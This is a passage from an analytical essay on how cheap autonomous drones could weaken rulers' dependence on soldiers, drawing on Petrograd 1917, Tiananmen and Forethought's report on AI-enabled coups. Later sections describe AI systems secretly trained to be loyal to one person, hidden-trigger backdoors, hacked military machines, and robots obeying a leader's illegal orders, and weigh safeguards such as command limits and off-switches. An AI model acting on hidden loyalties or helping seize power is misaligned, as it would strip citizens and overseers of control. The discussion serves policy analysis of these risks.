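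Autonomy need not cost the resistance much more. A computer like those in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage costs a few hundred dollars, which would add about 5 per cent to the price of a $6,250 agricultural drone. Once someone had leaked or published good targeting software, copying it would be free. Export controls might stop a country from buying a million such computers, but stopping a militia from smuggling in 500 would be much harder.

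The military would gain more overall, because it could buy more autonomous drones and has a greater shortage of willing soldiers. It had about 400,000 troops before the coup and now has 134,000, many of them conscripts. Autonomous drones would let it keep fighting after losses that would now leave it without enough infantry. The resistance's greatest advantage is that many people will risk their lives for it, and this would matter less if the military no longer needed people to risk theirs.

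But autonomous drones could not govern the territory they attacked. If the military sent all its soldiers into the areas it doesn't control, it would have about one for every two square kilometres there and none left to guard the cities. Drones could make the roads too dangerous for guerrillas, but the military would still need people to run villages, collect taxes and find out who was helping the resistance.

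The military could try to empty those areas instead. Arnold reports that the war has already destroyed more than 100,000 homes and displaced over 3.5 million people. If the military ordered drones to attack anyone who remained, the software would no longer have to tell fighters from civilians, and guerrillas would have no civilians to hide among.

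## Rulers and citizens when force needs few soldiers

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Smith argues that ordinary people had political influence because rulers needed soldiers with guns, and that rulers also had reason to fear a population that could learn to shoot in its spare time. Robot armies would end both the need and the fear, so a small group could treat everyone else as it liked.

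Smith worried at least as much about rich people as about governments. If machines took most jobs, he argued, the last resort would be to tax the machines' owners to support everyone else, but owners with private drone armies could refuse to pay.

He admits that the power of numbers has often produced tyrannies. But he argues that Stalin and Mao still had to win people over, and that their regimes softened when people "wised up", whereas rulers with robots could ignore public opinion for ever. Stalin and Mao are poor examples, because both died in office after famines that killed millions, and their successors in the party largely decided how far to reform. A population that supplies millions of soldiers can evidently remain powerless for decades.

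### Did guns give ordinary people the vote?

The idea that soldiers earn political rights is ancient. Stokes-Avery's *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* quotes Aristotle's observation that Greek states gave more people political rights as their infantry grew stronger.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea a modern form in 1954. He argued that inequality tends to narrow when rulers need a large share of the population to serve in the armed forces, a share known as the military participation ratio. But he thought inequality also depended on how easily armed people could suppress unarmed ones. A blog post about his work, *Stanislav Andreski*, quotes his warning about "the increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population". He expected future armies to combine wide participation with strict obedience, and thought this would make societies less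 equal.

In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that rulers conceded the vote when they needed mass armies. When rulers could hire enough soldiers, they bargained instead with property owners, who got secure property and a say over taxes. Most other people got very little.

But guns alone did not create mass armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and looked for sharp changes in army size and the share of the population under arms. Both rose sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Both fell after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars treat as the start of mass warfare, made no significant difference across the group.

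Before railways, food limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but they couldn't carry months of supplies, so an army mostly ate what it found on the land it crossed. An army of a million would soon have starved. Trains let states feed armies of up to 10 per cent of their population.

States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would produce the same pattern. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war often took over railways and influenced their routes, but rarely built more track. They have no such evidence for cruise missiles, so their explanation of why armies shrank is less well supported.

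These findings move the important change from about 1400, where Smith puts it, to the middle of the nineteenth century. The later date fits the history of voting better. As late as 1831, fewer than one adult in ten in England could vote, although infantry with guns had dominated European battlefields for centuries. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 and over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

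In comparisons across many countries, conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. It had no detectable effect on other parts of democracy, and it did not protect democracies from coups.

Some groups also got much more for their service than others. The scholar Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet many in the southern states could not vote until 1965. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without having fought.

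### Big armies without democracy, and democracy without big armies

Many dictators have had mass armies. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) gives a "force ratio", presumably soldiers per 1,000 people, of 23.5 for Cuba and 7.5 for Finland. Of the two, only Finland was a democracy, even though it bordered the Soviet Union, which had invaded it in 1939. North Korea today has more than a million soldiers in a population of about 26 million. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since.

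The period since 1970 fits Smith's history especially poorly. The great powers cut their armies, and the United States ended conscription in 1973, a decade after the last British conscripts went home. If rulers had tolerated democracy because they needed soldiers, it should have retreated, but it spread from about 40 countries in the mid-1970s to around 120 by 2000. Institutions can outlast whatever created them, and democracy has since stopped spreading, but a quarter of a century of growth still counts against Smith's history.

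*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an April 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives two explanations of democracy that depend less on soldiers, alongside the military one. One is that people accept higher taxes from a state they regard as their own, and that weapons became so expensive that only states with broad support could afford enough of them. Smith's later essay in Noahpinion also treats taxes as important, citing the historian Paul Kennedy's finding that the best tax collectors tended to win the wars of the gunpowder era.

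The other explanation in the LessWrong essay is that elections replace civil wars. A movement strong enough to win a war can usually win a vote, so it has little reason to fight.

Cheap drones could undermine both explanations, because an unpopular government with modest revenue could afford many of them. Drones could also weaken a government's reasons to accept losing an election. A vote is a rough count of how many fighters each side could raise. If 60 per cent of voters choose the opposition and everyone would fight with rifles, the government can expect to lose a civil war, so it does better to leave office. If only the government has a large drone force, the vote no longer shows who would win a war, and the government's main reason to leave is respect for the rules.

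The essay presents this forecast as a possibility and offers no data for it. The history does show that democracies can do without mass armies. But a small professional army still consists of people, and autonomous drones could replace most of them, which would be a bigger change than the end of conscription.

### When soldiers refuse

Whatever the origins of democracy, a ruler's dependence on soldiers matters because somebody has to carry out an order to shoot, and that person can refuse, change sides or fail to turn up. Walter (2026), in *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, describes this as one of two problems that governments have always faced in a mass rebellion, along with finding the rebels.

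The fall of the Russian monarchy in March 1917 shows how quickly soldiers' refusal to obey can decide the outcome. Strikes and bread protests began in the capital, Petrograd, on 8 March, and within two days about 200,000 workers had joined. The city had a garrison of at least 160,000 soldiers, far more than needed to clear the streets. On the evening of 10 March, Tsar Nicholas II, who was at army headquarters hundreds of kilometres away, ordered General Sergei Khabalov to end the disorder the next day.

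On 11 March the soldiers obeyed orders and fired into the crowds, killing dozens of people. A training unit of the Volynsky Regiment did some of the worst shooting. That night its men talked about what they had done, and in the morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade other regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. Khabalov was left with perhaps 2,000 loyal men, who gave up the following day. The tsar abdicated on 15 March after his senior generals advised him to.

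The mutiny was one of several causes. The war had gone badly, food was short and the generals had lost confidence in the tsar. But the authorities had put down strikes before, and on 11 March they seemed to be succeeding again. They failed the next day because the soldiers who had fired refused to fire again.

Refusing orders doesn't always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and his army went into the city under other officers. China's leaders also brought in units from distant provinces, whose soldiers had fewer ties to the protesters. In an older version of this method, mentioned in the LessWrong essay, rulers recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

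A refusal to obey orders is most dangerous to a ruler when it spreads faster than the ruler can find replacements. In Petrograd, each regiment that changed sides made it safer for the next to follow, but in Beijing one general's refusal did not spread.

### What changes if machines replace the soldiers

Khabalov's last 2,000 men could not control a city of more than two million people with rifles. If they had been autonomous drone crews, with each team of two making 60 launches a day, they could have launched 60,000 drones a day. They might then have continued the fight, and Khabalov would have needed the loyalty of about one soldier in 80.

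A ruler who needs so few people can also choose them more carefully. Suppose that 95 per cent of a garrison of 160,000 would refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that relies on rifles has probably lost the city, but one with drones still has 8,000 willing people, four times as many as it needs in this example, provided it has identified and trained them in advance.

The drones would not have to be fully autonomous, which matters because fully autonomous drones are probably still experimental. Walter points out that a person could authorise each attack while machines found, identified and followed the target. If one officer can approve 600 targets in ten hours, a hundred willing officers can approve 60,000. A law requiring human approval would therefore do little to restore the check that the Petrograd garrison provided, because the ruler would choose the officers who gave the approval.

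But a government needs to do much more than kill people. The strikers in Petrograd wanted bread, and drones would not have brought any into the city. Drones also can't search a flat, run a prison or drive a train. The abstract of *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) states that "seeing is not enforcing". Even a ruler with excellent surveillance relies on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey.

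Surveillance also makes mistakes, and rulers can't minimise false alarms and missed threats at the same time. As *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains, any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold. A low threshold marks many harmless people, whose punishment creates new opponents, while a high one misses real threats. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. A low threshold might catch 8,000 organisers but also mark 100,000 innocent people. A higher one might mark only 10,000 innocent people but catch only 4,000 organisers. Autonomous weapons would make these lists easier to act on, but no more accurate.

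The loyal crews would also have to protect their drones. The mutineers in Petrograd seized tens of thousands of rifles from the city's arsenals, and they could have taken a warehouse of drones the same way. Drones that need passwords would be harder to use than rifles, although mutinous technicians might be able to help.

Human soldiers can also overthrow elected governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Drones that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than an ambitious general's troops would, but that protection would depend on whose orders the drones obey.

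Walter expects technology to help rebels at first, because engineers and programmers outside government can build cheap weapons quickly, but thinks governments will eventually gain more. Governments have more money, factories and data, and fight on their own territory. Walter guesses that many survivors of a rebellion might then decide that living under a dictatorship was better than dying. Ukrainians have kept fighting under drone attack for years, but they are resisting a foreign conquest rather than their own government.

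### Machines loyal to one leader

In the Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument further than Walter does. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers completely. These systems would be far more capable than a drone that recognises a truck. They argue that such systems could allow a single person to carry out a coup without any human supporters.

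This could happen in quite an ordinary way. During a crisis, a government hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The president, who is formally the commander-in-chief, insists that the machines obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. This causes no problems until the president gives an illegal order and some of the machines obey it.

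A human army's written rules have the same ambiguity, but thousands of officers would each interpret the order, and some would decide against the president. A fleet of identical machines would probably all respond the same way.

Forethought also considers AI systems with loyalties that the army doesn't know about. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to be secretly loyal to him or her, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones they help build. Researchers have already made AI models with aims that stay hidden until a particular signal appears, but only as simple demonstrations. Forethought accepts that inserting a secret loyalty into a major AI system unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025, but expects this to become easier when AI does most of the development work and fewer people are watching.

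An outsider could also take over an army's machines by hacking them, or secretly build new ones. Neither route requires most of the army to be autonomous, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

An openly loyal force is a more plausible danger than a secretly loyal one, because leaders already want obedient forces and have the authority to ask for them. It also requires less advanced technology. A president could threaten a parliament with enough armed drones and a few hundred people willing to launch them, even if the machines were not cleverer than any expert.

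### Whom a ruler would still need

**Taxpayers and workers.** Most governments depend on revenue from people who work, which gives citizens some power even if nobody needs them as soldiers. In an economy worth $100 billion a year, a strike that halved output would cost almost $1 billion a week. The government could easily afford to threaten the strikers with 50,000 FPV drones, which would cost $25 million, but the drones could not make up for the lost work.

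Rulers with oil or gas revenue already depend less on taxpayers. Smith cites Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, and asks what such countries will look like when repression becomes cheaper. Forethought thinks other governments could end up in the same position if they collected most of their revenue from a few AI companies. Workers would then lose their leverage too, but that would require AI to replace most human work, a far larger change than replacing infantry.

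**Engineers.** In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky makes the best case that automated rule would not free dictators from their subordinates. He argues that capable subordinates are dangerous, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and get a badly run state. AI appeals to dictators because it can watch officials or replace them, but engineers have to build and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes chose new ones.

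An engineer might be able to bring down a ruler without attacking anyone, by delaying a few warnings or making a recognition system fail for several hours. Russia's government evidently knows how much it needs technical specialists. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

This is a good objection to the idea that machines could make a ruler independent of everybody, but it is less comforting for citizens. A few hundred well-paid engineers can bargain for money and privileges for themselves, as the Roman guards did, without asking for anything on behalf of the public. The soldiers in Petrograd, by contrast, were conscripts with families and grievances much like those of the people in the streets.

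**Officials.** Maria Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate as quietly protecting democracy, and warns that AI surveillance could expose them. But officials can resist surveillance. Those who install a system have many chances to make it work badly, and local governments can stop using it. Gunitsky gives the example of Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments disliked it so much that they began to abandon it in 2019.

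Most autocracies can't build the best AI, so they have to rent it from foreign companies. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years, but American companies will run its main new data centre. In June 2026 the American government issued an export order barring all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

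A supplier can't switch off a drone so easily. Once a ruler has the drone and a copy of its software, the supplier can withhold only updates and spare parts. Dependence on foreign AI therefore constrains rulers more when they automate government than when they automate violence.

Many rulers divide their armed forces among an army, a presidential guard and an interior ministry so that no single commander can overthrow them. If each force had its own drones, the others might stop one that attempted a coup. The forces might also fight each other, as Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces have done since 2023. Rival drone forces can prevent one person from holding all the power without making ordinary people safer.

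### Owning the factory and giving the order

The argument that manufacturing capacity matters between states is based on wars in which both sides lose huge numbers of drones. A ruler facing unarmed citizens loses very few, so a single large purchase might last for years. Stored drones would also stay useful for longer, because they go out of date mainly when an enemy adapts to them, and a crowd doesn't have equipment such as jammers.

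Drones cost little compared with what rulers already pay for reliable guards. Gunitsky reports that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company $500 million for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down internal revolts. The same money would buy about 700,000 FPV drones with simple targeting computers, at $700 each. Drones are not a direct substitute for a battalion, since they can't guard a building, but price would not stop a small, rich autocracy from buying them.

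A country can therefore be far behind in drone production and still have a government strong enough to ignore its people. A democracy with enormous drone factories may be safe from this danger if no single person can order the drones to attack.

Factory owners would have some power too. They could refuse to deliver drones or hide a fault in the software, and a company that made enough drones could keep some. But to use them as an army, the owner would also need people to launch them and explosives, which governments usually control, and employees might notice and report the plan. So Smith's rich man with a private drone army is less likely than a head of state who misuses an official one.

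Forethought takes the private route more seriously because it imagines factories run by AI, with no human workers to report what was happening. It recommends that governments judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its owners intend. A plant that builds delivery drones could need nearly as much oversight as an arms factory if it could switch to weapons quickly and discreetly.

Factory workers are a weaker check on a government than soldiers, who can refuse an order when they receive it. Workers have to refuse months earlier, probably without knowing how the government will use the drones, because the drones are already built by the time their purpose is clear.

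### Safeguards

Forethought proposes rules intended mainly for democracies, and several of them try to restore the protection that came from needing many people.

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many drones one person can command. Suppose an army has 100,000 autonomous drones and no officer may control more than 1,000. A president who wanted to use them all would need 100 officers to cooperate. But if 5,000 drones were enough to seize the capital, the president would need only five. The limit therefore has to be based on the smallest force that could carry out a coup rather than on the total size of the army.

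Another version requires several people to approve a large operation, and may also let a court veto it. If five officials decide independently and each has an even chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that all five approve it is about 3 per cent. But a president who appoints all five can make their approval much more likely, so who chooses the officials matters at least as much as how many there are.

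Governments could also buy from several suppliers, so that one dishonest company could not control the whole force. If one of four equal suppliers secretly made its drones disloyal, they would face three times as many loyal drones, giving the loyal side a ninefold advantage under the square law. That advantage matters only if someone orders the loyal drones to fight in time. Forethought adds that the companies should not all use AI from the same developer, because one hidden flaw could then affect every drone.

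The most direct replacement for soldiers who refuse illegal orders would be machines designed to do the same. But the law is difficult to apply in a constitutional crisis, when this safeguard would matter. The president and the courts may each say that the other is acting illegally, and a leader with good lawyers could describe a coup as defending the constitution. An army might also hesitate to buy weapons that could refuse an order during a war.

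Forethought tentatively suggests a clearer rule, that autonomous weapons must never fire on the country's own citizens. Only human soldiers, who could still refuse, would deal with a rebellion. This is probably the best of the proposals, because soldiers and the public could recognise a violation at once. But an invaded country has to use its drones at home, as Ukraine does, and the software would have to tell an invader from a citizen. A ban on all attacks inside the border would be easier to program, but it would stop the country from using the drones to defend itself.

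An army could also use a single update to remove a ban written into software. Requiring several independent offices to sign each update would help, and so would storing a digital fingerprint of the approved software in several places, so that inspectors could detect changes.

An off-switch seems simpler, and Forethought wants one that people can operate remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But a drone with no antenna, like those found in Zaporizhzhia, can't receive a signal to stop, and an enemy that learned the signal could disable the whole force. An off-switch therefore suits drones that guard a capital in peacetime better than drones at the front. It protects citizens from the president only if somebody else controls it.

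A determined leader could cancel many of these rules. Forethought replies that some, such as conditions in a supplier's contract, would be hard for a leader to change alone, and that many leaders seize power only when they see an easy opportunity. That is plausible for a democracy with working courts, and it is a reason to adopt the rules before the army has the weapons. Otherwise, the government would have to ask a president who already controls, say, 100,000 drones to give them up.

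None of this helps people who already live under a dictator, because the dictator would write the rules. The countries that make the drones could refuse to sell to dictators, or sell them only models with built-in limits. China, by contrast, went on supplying Myanmar's military. Manufacturing capacity does matter here, because a country that dominates production can help decide which rulers can do without their soldiers.
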